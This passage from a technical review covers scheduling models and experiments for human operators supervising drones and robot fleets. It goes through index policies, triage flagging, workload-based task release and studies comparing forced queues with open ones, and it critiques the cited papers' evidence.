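| Robust | 14.99 | 0.12 |

The ordinary schedule ran past the end of the mission 16.8% of the time. Each task was worth 5 to 10 points, so these figures would fit a schedule that usually earns about 18 points but loses a task worth about 6 points in about one run in six. Avoiding that risk lowers the average score by 12%.

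Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the points measure. If they cover everything that matters, including how bad the worst outcomes are, the schedule with the higher average is the better choice under decision theory. Bertuccelli and Cummings argue that a plan that regularly fails could lose the operator's trust, which the points don't measure. In other simulations, where every task was available from the start, moderate caution raised the average as well, but too much caution lowered it. Moderate caution doubled the reward on some short missions and added about 7% on longer ones, where ordinary schedules overran less often. Nobody tested the robust schedule on people in this work, so the effect on trust is a conjecture.

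### Vehicles that change while they wait

A drone can often change its own deadline, which everything so far has treated as fixed. Ortiz and Langbort (2011), in *On Multi-UAV Scheduling for Human Operator Target Identification*, consider two drones that share one operator and one screen. Software chooses which drone's video to show. When each drone detects a target ahead, the software also adjusts the drones' speeds so that the second target is still in view when the operator finishes with the first.

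They prove that the operator will see every target for the required time if targets along each drone's route are far enough apart and the speeds and camera view are within certain limits. In two sets of 50 simulated missions, each with ten targets per drone, the operator needed two seconds for each target. Every mission succeeded with their method, compared with 72% in one set and 76% in the other with a simpler rule for switching speeds.

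The perfect score mostly confirms the proof, because the simulated targets were never closer together than the proof requires. The gap between the methods may also be smaller than it looks. A mission failed if the operator missed even one of 20 targets, so the simple rule's 28% failure rate could mean that it lost as few as 1.4% of targets. Still, slowing a drone down can save a case that no reordering could save, and this is the only method in this section that does it.

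Robots may also get into or out of trouble while the operator is busy elsewhere. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models a fleet of delivery robots that travel through a city and sometimes get stuck. An operator can free a stuck robot or take over one that is still moving but approaching a difficult stretch. Computing the best allocation for every combination of robot states quickly becomes impractical as the fleet grows, because ten robots with 20 possible states each have about ten trillion combinations.

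Their alternative is an index rule, which scores each robot on its own state and sends operators to the robots with the highest scores. Their score is the Whittle index. Suppose a robot had to pay for every second of an operator's attention. The index is the price at which buying help and working alone are equally good for the robot. Below that price, help is worth buying.

In the simplest case, this gives back the c-mu rule. Suppose a stuck robot costs c points a second, the operator has a probability q of freeing it in each second, and a freed robot costs nothing more. Let γ be a number slightly below 1 by which the calculation discounts each later second. Paying a price λ for help until the robot is free costs (c + λ) / (1 − γ(1 − q)) in total. Leaving it stuck forever costs c / (1 − γ). The two are equal when

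λ = c × q × γ / (1 − γ)

The last part is the same for all robots, so the ranking depends only on c × q, the cost of waiting multiplied by the speed of service. For a robot that is still moving, the index also reflects how likely it is to get stuck soon, which the c-mu rule can't account for.

The method works only if raising the price of help never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before, a property called indexability. The main contribution of Dahiya and colleagues is a set of conditions that guarantee indexability and that software can check for one robot at a time. Even when these conditions hold, the index rule is not always optimal, because it solves an easier problem in which the number of robots receiving help has to stay within the limit only on average. In their simulations, the rule came close to the optimum and did better than rules based on one or two steps of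 lookahead.

The model also assumes that the software has each robot's chances of success with and without help, and that the robots don't affect one another, unlike the stranded cars in San Francisco.

Dahiya (2023), in *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, considers several robots that request help with their routes at the same moment. A greedy rule picks the robot whose travel time would fall the most, reserves the operator's time for it, and repeats the choice with the time that remains. Dahiya argues that each robot added to the plan brings a smaller gain, because earlier robots have already taken some of the operator's time. Picking the largest gain now is therefore unlikely to prevent a much larger one later.

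In simulations with two to five robots, the greedy order achieved more than 80% of the best order's reduction in travel time and took roughly a hundredth of the time to compute. Its results got slightly worse as robots were added. Five robots have only 120 possible orders, so software could try them all. The greedy rule would be more useful for larger groups, which these simulations did not cover.

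### Sorting with an unreliable flag

Many systems flag some cases as urgent and put them ahead of the rest, with FIFO order inside each group, instead of computing a full ranking. Software makes mistakes about which cases are urgent, and queueing theory can predict how those mistakes affect waiting times.

Suppose the load is 0.8 and 10% of cases are urgent. The software flags 90% of the urgent cases and 10% of the others. So 18% of all cases get a flag, half of them wrongly, and flagged cases alone create a load of 0.144. Review times vary randomly around the same mean for both groups, and the operator always finishes the current review before taking the next case.

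Under FIFO, the simple queueing model gives a mean wait of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 review times. A flagged case waits for the review in progress, which takes 0.8 review times on average (counting the moments when the operator is free), and for any flagged cases that came before it. That gives

wait for a flagged case = 0.8 / (1 − 0.144) = 0.93 review times

An unflagged case finds the same total amount of work ahead of it as under FIFO, because reordering does not create or remove any work. But newly flagged cases can overtake it while it waits, so

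wait for an unflagged case = 4 / (1 − 0.144) = 4.67 review times

Urgent cases wait 1.31 review times on average, about a third as long as under FIFO. The 90% that the software flags wait 0.93 review times, while the 10% it misses wait 4.67, which is 17% longer than under FIFO. For a patrol with 25-second reviews, a flagged urgent case waits 23 seconds and a missed one waits 117, compared with 100 under FIFO.

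The formulas imply that sorting shortens the average wait of urgent cases whenever the software flags a larger share of urgent cases than of harmless ones. Even an inaccurate flag can easily meet this condition, but the urgent cases it misses wait longer. If the software wrongly flagged 50% of harmless cases instead of 10%, urgent cases would wait an average of 1.97 review times, still less than half the FIFO figure. Those it missed would wait 7.04 review times, unless the system set a maximum waiting time.

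Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, developed a model of this kind at the US Food and Drug Administration for software that flags medical scans. In their model, unlike in the calculation above, the radiologist interrupts the current scan when a flagged one arrives and returns to it later without losing any progress. With the same inputs as before, interrupting lowers the wait for flagged cases to 0.17 review times and raises it for the rest to 4.84. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish the scan in front of them. A drone operator who has to reinterpret a half-examined picture would also lose time that the model does not count.

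In Thompson and colleagues' main example, one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan at a load of 0.8. One patient in ten has the disease, and the software flags 95% of those patients and 12% of the others. Patients with the disease get their reading about 36 minutes sooner on average than under first-in, first-out order, where the wait is 40 minutes. Those the software misses wait about 50 minutes. Elsewhere the paper puts the saving in a clinic this busy at about an hour, which can't be right for one radiologist if the wait was only 40 minutes. The savings are much smaller when the load is low, because there is hardly any queue to reorder. The formulas closely matched the paper's simulations, which supports the mathematics, but real scans may not arrive at random or take the times the model assumes.

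A yes-or-no flag also discards information about how likely a case is to be urgent. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* studies queues in which nobody knows for certain which of two types a customer belongs to, as when a triage nurse has to judge patients quickly. If delay costs grow at a constant rate, the c-mu argument still holds with expected costs in place of known ones. Of two equally long cases, one that is 60% likely to be urgent should go ahead of one that is 30% likely, but a system that flags both treats them alike.

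Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) point out in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* that triage can take substantial time and produce errors, so it isn't always worth doing. At a load of 0.8, an operator who sorted every case would reach a load of 1 if sorting a case took a quarter as long as reviewing it and saved no time later. The queue would then grow without limit, however well the operator sorted it. Software can sort cases without using the operator's time, but the order then depends on how well the software assesses cases that were already hard for it to classify.

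## Models of how fast to feed the operator

The ordering rules in the previous section do not account for changes in the operator's working speed. An operator who has worked without a break for half an hour may slow down, and one who has had nothing to do may need a while to get going. Accuracy also depends on how long the operator looks at a picture. Some engineers have therefore included the operator's recent work in the queueing model, to work out when to show the next case and how long the operator should spend on it.

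### When to release the next case

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe the operator's state by a single number, utilisation, which is roughly the fraction of recent time that the operator has been busy. If x is utilisation, then

change in x per second = (1 − x) / τ while the operator works, and −x / τ while the operator rests

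Utilisation, x, rises towards 1 during work and decays towards 0 during rest. The constant τ (tau) sets how quickly past work stops affecting x. If τ is 300 seconds, five minutes of rest lowers x from 0.80 to 0.29. The time a review takes, S(x), depends on x when the review starts. Savla and Frazzoli have in mind a U-shaped curve, with reviews slow after a long idle spell or too much work and fastest somewhere in between.

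Their policy releases a new case only if the operator is free and utilisation is at or below a set threshold. Above that threshold, a free operator rests even if cases are waiting.

To find the best threshold, imagine that the operator starts a review at utilisation x, finishes it, and rests until utilisation falls back to x. This cycle takes

cycle time = τ × ln(1 + (e^(S(x)/τ) − 1) / x)

and the best threshold is the x with the shortest cycle. Suppose a review takes 20 seconds when x is 0.5 and rises along a parabola to 40 seconds when x is 0 or 1, with τ at 300 seconds. The shortest cycle then starts at a utilisation of about 0.70. It consists of 23 seconds of work and 9 of rest, which allows about 110 cases an hour. An operator who never rests drifts towards a utilisation of 1, where each review takes 40 seconds, and answers only 90 an hour.

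Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other pattern of work and rest can sustain a higher rate. They take any series of reviews that ends at the utilisation where it began and rearrange it into single cycles, none of which allows a higher rate than the shortest one. If cases arrive faster than one per shortest cycle, the queue grows without limit under any release rule. At that rate or below, the threshold policy keeps the queue within some fixed length.

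The threshold matters most after a surge. Suppose cases arrive every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, and the operator takes each one as it comes. Reviews settle at about 20 seconds, with 16 seconds of rest in between. Then ten extra cases arrive at once. An operator who works without a pause clears about half the backlog in 11 minutes, but by then each review takes 36 seconds, so cases arrive as fast as the operator can answer them. Reviews slow further to 40 seconds, and the backlog then grows by ten cases an hour. With the threshold policy, the operator clears the whole backlog within an hour.

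The threshold needs to be exact only when the system runs close to its limit. At 100 cases an hour, any threshold between about 0.55 and 0.89 would keep this queue bounded. At 110, the threshold would have to be very close to 0.70.

The guarantee covers the length of the queue but not how long a particular case waits. It also assumes that cases arrive at regular intervals, need equal work, never expire, and go to the operator in order of arrival. Deadlines are the most serious omission for a referral queue. In the five-boat example, a nine-second pause after each review would make earliest deadline first miss boat A's deadline by eight seconds.

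In *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli later let the amount of work vary between cases and proved that this raises the highest sustainable rate. This is surprising because in a queue with a fixed-speed server, such variation leaves the limit unchanged and makes waits longer. They also showed that if reviews never get slower as utilisation rises, pauses have no benefit, so the operator should get a new case as soon as the last one is finished.

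### How long to spend on each case

Savla and Frazzoli let the operator decide when a review is finished. Software could instead recommend how long to view each case, which makes sense if accuracy depends predictably on viewing time.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, assume that the chance of a correct answer follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve that stays low for the first few seconds, rises quickly, then levels off. Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, instead assume a concave curve, on which each second helps less than the one before.

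The two assumptions lead to opposite advice. Suppose an operator has 200 seconds for ten identical pictures and divides the time equally among those they review. The table uses 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 0.3t)) as the S-shaped curve and 1 − e^(−0.06t) as the concave one, where t is the viewing time in seconds.

| Pictures reviewed | Seconds each | Correct answers, S-shaped curve | Correct answers, concave curve |
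|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 22 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 25 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 29 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 33 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

With the S-shaped curve, the operator does best to skip two of the ten pictures, because hurrying through all ten means stopping each review just as accuracy is rising fastest. If two pictures are both on the early, steepening part of the curve, moving one second of review time from one to the other gains more accuracy than it loses, and so does moving the next second. The best plan therefore never leaves several pictures half examined. Srivastava and colleagues prove that it gives some pictures equal time and the rest none.

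On a concave curve, the same transfer does harm because the second was worth more to the picture that loses it, so equal time for every picture is best. Bastopcu and Ulukus also keep utilisation between a floor and a ceiling. In their solution, the operator works without rest until utilisation reaches the ceiling, then alternates between rest and work, finishing each later case exactly at the ceiling. Cases before and after that point may get different amounts of time, but the operator processes all of them.

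Srivastava and colleagues also consider pictures that lose value while they wait, which makes skipping more attractive. The longer the line, the more value is lost during each second spent on one picture. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, each unfinished picture loses 0.005 points a second, and accuracy follows the S-shaped curve above. With ten pictures in line, the best policy skips four immediately rather than giving any picture only ten seconds. It spends 27 seconds on the next one and gradually more on the others, up to 34 seconds on the last.

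These calculations give a skipped picture no points, but a skipped case in a referral queue would get the default action, which may well be right. If the default were right half the time, hurrying through all ten pictures would give five correct actions, the same as reviewing none. The best plan would be to review seven and leave three to the default, for an average of 8.0 correct actions.

So the case for skipping depends on what happens in the first seconds of a review. In the drift-diffusion model, a common account of such decisions, noisy evidence accumulates until time runs out and the operator picks the side it favours. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses this model and describes its accuracy curve as a sigmoid. But with the settings in the paper's case study, an operator who starts out neutral is right 50% of the time at the start, 83%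 after ten time units and 97% after 40. That curve rises fastest at the beginning, so it supports reviewing every case.

A slow start returns if the operator begins with a strong expectation that a little evidence can't change, or needs time to get oriented before using any evidence. Both seem likely for referrals, since the operator has to work out what the picture shows and why the software flagged it. Deliberately skipping some cases may therefore make sense, but how many to skip depends on a curve that designers would have to measure.

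Ordinary records of review times are a poor way to measure how an operator's accuracy changes with time spent on a case. The operators in Bertuccelli and colleagues' data chose when to stop, so the long, less successful searches probably included more of the difficult pictures. A better experiment would cut reviews off at random times and record how often the operator was right.

### Choosing where the camera looks

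If the operator can't keep up, the system can also change which pictures it collects. Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, model a vehicle that photographs several regions and sends the pictures to one operator, who handles them in order of arrival. Software chooses which region to visit next, whether to skip a picture, and how long the operator should spend looking at each one and resting afterwards.

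The choices are linked through a running score for each region. The score rises when the operator reports an anomaly and falls, though never below zero, when the operator reports nothing. A longer look generally moves the score further because the operator's answer is more reliable. Once the score crosses a threshold, the software declares an anomaly. Until then, the vehicle returns to a region more often as its score rises. How often it visits also depends on the distance between regions and how hard the pictures are to judge. In a simulation with four regions, one was close to all the others, which favoured frequent visits, but its pictures were easy to judge, so it needed fewer visits.

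Simulations in the same paper suggest a limit on how many pictures are worth collecting. As the arrival rate rose, the average benefit per picture stayed nearly constant up to a critical rate and then fell. The total benefit per unit of time stopped growing at about the same point, where a new picture arrived just as the operator finished the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues recommend designing the system for that rate. Their bound on how long an anomaly can go undetected assumes that the operator reviews every picture, so it doesn't hold as stated if the software skips any. Designers can mark some pictures as mandatory, but the software then has to save time on the others.

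In the 2013 case study, the queue grew substantially while the operator examined pictures from a suspicious region at length. After the software declared an anomaly, it skipped all but one of the waiting pictures. This may do little harm when a vehicle keeps returning to the same four regions, because it will soon photograph them again. But a coastal patrol may see a boat only once, so skipping its picture could mean that nobody ever examines the boat.

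### How good is the evidence for the inverted U?

The U-shaped curve for review times comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, according to which performance rises with mental arousal up to a point and then falls. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice with electric shocks of different strengths, and found that on harder tasks the mice learned fastest with moderate shocks. Applying this to a drone operator requires assuming that shock strength stands for arousal, arousal for workload, and workload for the share of recent time spent busy.

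The last of these is especially rough. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (Jog, La and colleagues, 2019) defines mental workload as the burden from both the difficulty and the frequency of tasks, and defends utilisation as a relevant measure of it. But in its most common form, utilisation records only whether the operator is busy, so ten minutes on easy pictures count the same as ten minutes on nearly unreadable ones. The law also implies that the best level of arousal is lower for harder tasks, so a single threshold for all cases could be wrong even if the law holds.

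There is little direct evidence from operators. Savla and Frazzoli found a U-shaped curve in an experiment they reported with two colleagues in 2008, but in their 2011 paper they call it only a "loose experimental justification" for the model. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012), they describe their further evidence as preliminary. A year later, Srivastava and colleagues cited that paper as having empirically validated the relation, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes.

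The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. An operator who happens to get several difficult pictures takes longer over them and is therefore busy for more of the time, so slow reviews and high utilisation would occur together even if being busy had no effect on speed. Separating the effect of difficulty from the effect of being busy would require an experiment that varies the pace of work at random.

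Most of the numbers in the simulations did not come from measurements of operators doing this work:

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times in the drift-diffusion model (2013) | A distribution | Fitted to reaction times from the 2008 experiment |
| Effect of sleep and time of day (2013) | Several constants | Default values from a published fatigue model |
| Accuracy curves for ten kinds of picture (2012) | Ten pairs of constants | Chosen for illustration |
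| Acceptable utilisation | 0.5 to 0.9 (2012), 0.4 to 0.85 (2018) | Chosen for illustration |
| τ, the memory of past work | 1 time unit (2012), 100 (2013) | Chosen for illustration |

The two values of τ describe very different operators. In one of the 2012 examples, ten cases share 25 time units, so an operator with a τ of 1 recovers almost completely in the average time for one case, 2.5 units. In the 2013 case study, τ is longer than the longest permitted review, so the effects of work persist across several cases.

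The 2013 paper also gives a formula for the delay before an operator starts taking in evidence: 54 − 155u + 132u² − 9, where u is utilisation. The delay is shortest at a utilisation of 0.59, where the formula gives a value slightly below zero, which is impossible. Yet the simulated operator rests until utilisation falls to 0.7, which the paper treats as the optimum. The error is small, but it shows that the simulation is weak evidence about the right amount of rest for a real person.

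Neither surveillance paper tested its complete system on people. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that operators might ignore the recommended viewing times, and that the estimates of an operator's abilities would need updating as the operator works. They suggest occasionally inserting control tasks into the queue and using the operator's responses to update the model. In an overloaded queue, each control task would take time from a real case.

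## Experiments comparing a fixed order with the operator's own choice

Most of the scheduling rules above assume that a review takes equally long whether the operator or the software chose the case. Several experiments with simulated robots bear on this assumption. It rests on what Lewis and colleagues call the attention-scheduling hypothesis, which is that software can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without making them less efficient. If this is right, a forced queue in the best order should beat an open queue, unless operators already choose the best order themselves. Otherwise, the time operators lose by following the software's list could cancel out the benefit of a better order.

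### Two experiments with search robots

Lewis and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested the hypothesis twice. Robots drove themselves along set routes through a simulated office building while participants looked for victims in the camera pictures and marked them on a map. Sometimes a robot failed and stopped until the participant manually drove it to the next point on its route.

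In the first experiment, 31 people each supervised six robots for 15 minutes with each of three displays: an open queue of alarms, a FIFO queue that showed one alarm at a time, and no alarms. A system crash destroyed the data from one person, leaving 30. All failures were equally hard to repair, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. If following directions does not hurt people's performance, the open queue and FIFO should have produced the same results.

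| First experiment | Open queue | FIFO | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the participant turned to failed robots | 933 s | 1,120 s | 1,210 s |
| Time before the participant turned to robots with a victim in view | 1,303 s | 1,548 s | 1,559 s |
| Time for which robots went unattended | 1,741 s | 1,887 s | 1,629 s |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 17.6 s | 16 s | 14.9 s |

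(A session lasted only 900 seconds, so the figures in the first three rows must be totals for several robots.)

The number of victims found, the area covered and the reported workload did not differ significantly between displays. But participants turned to robots with a victim in view about 16% sooner with the open queue than with FIFO (p = 0.041, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the displays had the same effect). On this measure, FIFO was hardly better than having no alarms. Participants also turned to failed robots later with FIFO than with the open queue, but some of that delay was unavoidable because a forced queue holds back later alarms.

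The evidence is weaker than it looks, because comparing three displays means making three comparisons on every measure, which raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction for this requires p to be below about 0.017, and none of the differences between pairs of displays in the first experiment does. The first experiment is the cleaner test of whether losing the choice does any harm, because in the second the displays also put the repairs in different orders.

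The second experiment had 30 participants, eight robots and four kinds of failure: a robot stuck on an obstacle, a frozen camera picture, controls that lagged by two or three seconds, and a map that stopped updating. In a pretest, ten people had repaired each kind. Map failures took longest, while stuck robots and frozen cameras were quickest to repair. The researchers used these times to build a shortest-job-first (SJF) queue, which they compared with a first-in-first-out (FIFO) queue and an open queue.

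| Second experiment | Open queue | FIFO | SJF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.13 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 293 m | 310 m |

Participants repaired significantly more robots with the open queue than with FIFO (p = 0.003). They repaired almost as many with SJF as with the open queue, but SJF's advantage over FIFO just missed the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057). Counting repairs favours SJF, because doing the quick ones first leaves the slow ones until the end of the session, when they may not get done.

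Participants found about the same number of victims with every display, but all the differences in missed victims were significant. A victim counted as missed if it appeared in a robot's camera picture and the participant never marked it. The higher number of misses with the open queue therefore implies that more victims came into view, about four more than with FIFO. A likely reason is that repaired robots drive on and film more rooms.

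The researchers used marking time to measure situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where each robot is and what is around it. A participant who has lost track of a robot needs longer to work out where on the map its victim belongs. In the second experiment, people marked victims fastest with the open queue and slowest with FIFO (p = 0.002), with SJF in between. The first experiment can't confirm this because the paper reports its results inconsistently. According to the text, marking took longest with the open queue, a result described there as a reversal, but the summary table lists the open queue as faster than having no alarms.

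Overall workload did not differ significantly in the second experiment either, but frustration was highest with the open queue. Seeing every waiting failure at once may frustrate people, even if it helps them work.

### Why the researchers call the hypothesis unconfirmed

SJF did not come last on any measure in the second experiment. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded from this, in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, and noted that SJF was statistically indistinguishable from the best display on every measure except missed victims. But when Lewis and colleagues, largely the same team, later considered both experiments together, they wrote that the results failed to confirm the hypothesis.

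The two papers evaluate SJF by different standards. The earlier one tests whether SJF kept up with the best display, which it mostly did. The later one tests whether SJF beat the open queue, as it should in theory if people work equally well under either display. A tie could mean that something cancelled out the advantage of the better order, or that participants with the open queue picked the quick repairs themselves, in which case the hypothesis predicts a tie. Comparing their choices with the SJF order would help distinguish these explanations.

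Lewis and colleagues suggest several reasons why a forced queue might slow operators down. Switching to a task may be harder if somebody else chose it. The software may also send the operator to a distant robot in unfamiliar surroundings. Or the operator may disregard the software's order because it conflicts with what they want to do.

Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the distance explanation in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring how far apart the two robots were each time a participant switched from one to another. In the first experiment the average was 22.7 for FIFO and 23.1 for the open queue. In the second it was 45.4 for FIFO, 43.0 for SJF and 42.6 for the open queue. The differences were not significant in either experiment. Distance therefore doesn't seem to explain the problem, and Lewis and colleagues call its cause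 unsolved. But their measure is crude, because it treats two robots on either side of a wall as close together and includes switches that participants made to look for victims, which would dilute any effect of the alarms.

These figures also point to a limitation of the forced queues. The software controlled which alarm participants saw, but they could still click on any robot's camera picture and take control of it. A display that allowed only one case at a time might reduce situation awareness more than these experiments suggest.

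### Alarms that miss half the failures

A forced queue might be riskier if the software often misses problems. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared an open queue with shortest job first (SJF) when the software reported 90% of robot failures and when it reported only 50%. Each of the 48 students used one display at one level of reliability and supervised six robots. Each robot had four failures and passed ten victims. The software's errors were missed failures, so the study did not test the effect of false alarms.

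With the open queue, participants who had the more reliable alarms repaired more robots (p = 0.055) and had more victims come into view, but they missed a larger share of those victims (p = 0.051). The differences in repairs and missed victims fall just short of significance for the open queue alone, but are significant when the two displays are combined. Chien and colleagues suggest that a steady stream of alarms drew people away from the main task of finding victims.

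Chien and colleagues found support for this in the participants' clicks, which they analysed with a hidden Markov model, a method that infers unobserved states of mind from a sequence of actions. With the open queue at 90%, people commonly selected a robot from the alarm panel, drove it by hand, returned it to automatic control, and went back to the panel. At 50%, they returned more often to the camera pictures, where they could notice both victims and failures that the software had missed.

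With SJF, reliability made no detectable difference to repairs or to the share of victims missed, which Chien and colleagues consider an advantage. Yao and Zhang likewise cite a comparison of the two displays as showing that SJF gives more stable robot performance. But the model included no state in which SJF users mainly selected robots from the alarm panel, at either level of reliability. They usually clicked on the camera pictures instead. The queue may have seemed robust because people hardly used it, so its errors did little harm. Or participants may have read the alarm and then clicked on the picture of the robot it named. The click data don't show which explanation is right.

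People reported the heaviest workload with the open queue at 90% and the lightest with SJF at 90% (p = 0.010). At 50%, they found the two displays about equally demanding. Showing one alarm at a time seems to reduce perceived workload mainly when there are many alarms.

If the students were divided evenly, each group had only 12 people. An experiment that compares two groups of 12 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large enough that the average person in the better group would outperform about 88% of the other. The study could easily have missed smaller differences that still matter to an operator. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper with preliminary results from the study, described the performance of the two displays as equivalent.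 To support that claim, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

### Manual, guided and automatic selection

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tested a more ambitious ranking, computed from a model of the whole mission. Participants had eight minutes to use a team of robots to bring 22 objects out of a simulated building. They scored a point for each object they brought out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for searching a video image. This task resembles a doubtful identification more closely than repairing a robot does.

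In an earlier study with this simulation, 16 people scored better on average with four or six robots than with eight. With eight, they tended to send in too many robots too late to get them all out. Crandall and colleagues used the recordings from that study to build a model of how long people spent on each robot, how long they took to choose the next one, and what robots did when left alone. They then searched for the priorities that would give the highest simulated score.

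Their policy ranked robots by what they needed, such as a new destination or help with picking up an object, and could change the ranking every minute. With 24 possible rankings in each of eight minutes, there were about 110 billion policies. A search algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the best policies it had found. The resulting policy gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. The model predicted that following it would raise the average score by nearly three points.

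Crandall and colleagues then asked 12 new participants to supervise eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, participants chose the robots themselves. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in automatic mode, it chose the next robot whenever the participant clicked "Next". Participants could switch off a recommendation in guided and automatic modes.

| Mode | Choices that matched the policy |
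|---|---|
| Manual | about 50% |
| Guided | about 60% |
| Automatic | over 95% |

Random choices would have matched about 30% of the time. Average scores were lower in automatic mode than in the other two modes, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.609). The test appears to treat the 36 scores as if they came from 36 people, although each participant contributed three. Comparing each person's own scores would have removed differences in skill between participants and made an effect of the display easier to detect.

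Automatic selection added about 1.6 seconds to each interaction compared with manual selection. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the time people needed to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. When they put the longer times into the model, its predictions agreed with the actual results in automatic mode. This is the most direct evidence that a forced queue reduces situation awareness, and the added time could lengthen waits substantially in a busy queue. If the coastal patrol's 25-second reviews took 26.6 seconds, the load with eight drones would rise from 0.83 to 0.89 and the mean wait from 125 seconds to 208. These increases would be smaller if the operator also saved time by not having to choose.

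The model had already failed once, because the team upgraded the computer between the two studies and the upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive. Participants then found a city in an average of 15 seconds instead of 20, so their results no longer matched the predictions. Crandall and colleagues had to give the model the new search times before they could use it for further study.

They conclude that such models should guide operators but not dictate to them. The mouse wheel gives more reason to doubt the predicted scores than the ranking, because the model still found no better policy after the correction. Some rules would be even less sensitive to a change like this. If every review became 25% faster, SJF and the c-mu rule would keep the same order, although a scheduler that plans around deadlines might fit in cases it had previously dropped.

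Eight of the 12 participants ranked guided mode first, and eight ranked automatic mode last. Many were frustrated that they couldn't pick a robot the software hadn't recommended, but participants reported a lower workload in automatic mode than in the other two. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, participants were instead most frustrated with the open queue, perhaps because the forced queues still let them click on other robots.

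Nine of the 12 participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, and one ignored them completely in guided mode. The scores in guided mode therefore largely reflect people's own choices and are a poor test of the policy's quality. Several other participants said that the highlighting sometimes drew their attention to a robot they would have overlooked, which suggests that a recommendation can be a useful reminder even to people who do not trust its order.

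### From broken robots to doubtful pictures

These participants were novices, not military operators. Trained operators might be better at following a forced queue, but they might also have better reasons to depart from it, so it is unclear which way using novices biases the results.

The work also differed, since most of the jobs in the Pittsburgh experiments involved driving a robot out of trouble, for which the operator has to know what is around it. A person can judge some still pictures without that knowledge. Others depend heavily on context, such as one of a boat that looks suspicious only because it left the same harbour as two others. An open queue might help an operator notice that connection, while a forced queue could show the three pictures several minutes apart.

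The lists were also short. A person can quickly look over eight robots, but not several hundred waiting pictures. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a forced queue might do better when choosing among the requests becomes harder. Their experiments provide little evidence about exclusion, because a failed robot simply waited for help. Crandall and colleagues' mission had a deadline, but it was the same for every robot.

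### Evidence in favour of software that chooses

*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest result in favour of automatic selection. Twelve people each managed 12 simulated robots with and without software that chose which one they should control, and they did significantly better with the software. It learned from the choices people made when they had few enough robots to keep track of them all, then applied the same priorities to the larger fleet, rather than using a general rule such as SJF.

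The learning method gives each robot a score based on its current state. It assumes that

probability of choosing a robot = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

and adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The choice of one robot shows only that it seemed to need help more than the others did. A simpler method treats every robot the person passed over as one that needed no help, which is wrong if two robots were in trouble at once. In tests with a simulated operator, Swamy and colleagues found that their method picked the correct robot 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

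People may find it easier to follow an order that reflects their own priorities, which would explain why automatic selection worked better here than in the other experiments. But the software was also compared with a weaker alternative, because participants without it had to manage 12 robots on their own. The study shows that help in choosing is better than none, but it does not compare a forced queue with a good open one. The software would also copy any mistakes people made in setting priorities when they had only a few robots.

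A larger study supports giving operators advice. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues describe software that advises an operator during search-and-rescue and warehouse tasks. *Human-multi-robot team collaboration using advising agents* reports trials of the same approach with more than 100 operators and both simulated and physical robots. The advice significantly improved team performance. This fits Crandall and colleagues' preference for guidance, but it doesn't show whether the operators would have done better or worse if the software had chosen for them.

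Nobody seems to have repeated the Pittsburgh comparison since 2020. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) proposes a new scheduling algorithm but tests it only in numerical simulations. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) had twenty participants, but it used software to choose who should help a nursing robot, not which request came first. The participants worked in pairs, one at a remote screen and the other beside the robot with an augmented-reality headset.

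*Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people remotely helped automated vehicles past road works. Requests went unattended longest when participants had four at once. The delays also varied most between participants when they had four requests, so a display that suits the average operator may suit many individuals poorly.

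## Experiments on scheduling aids and threat-ranked displays

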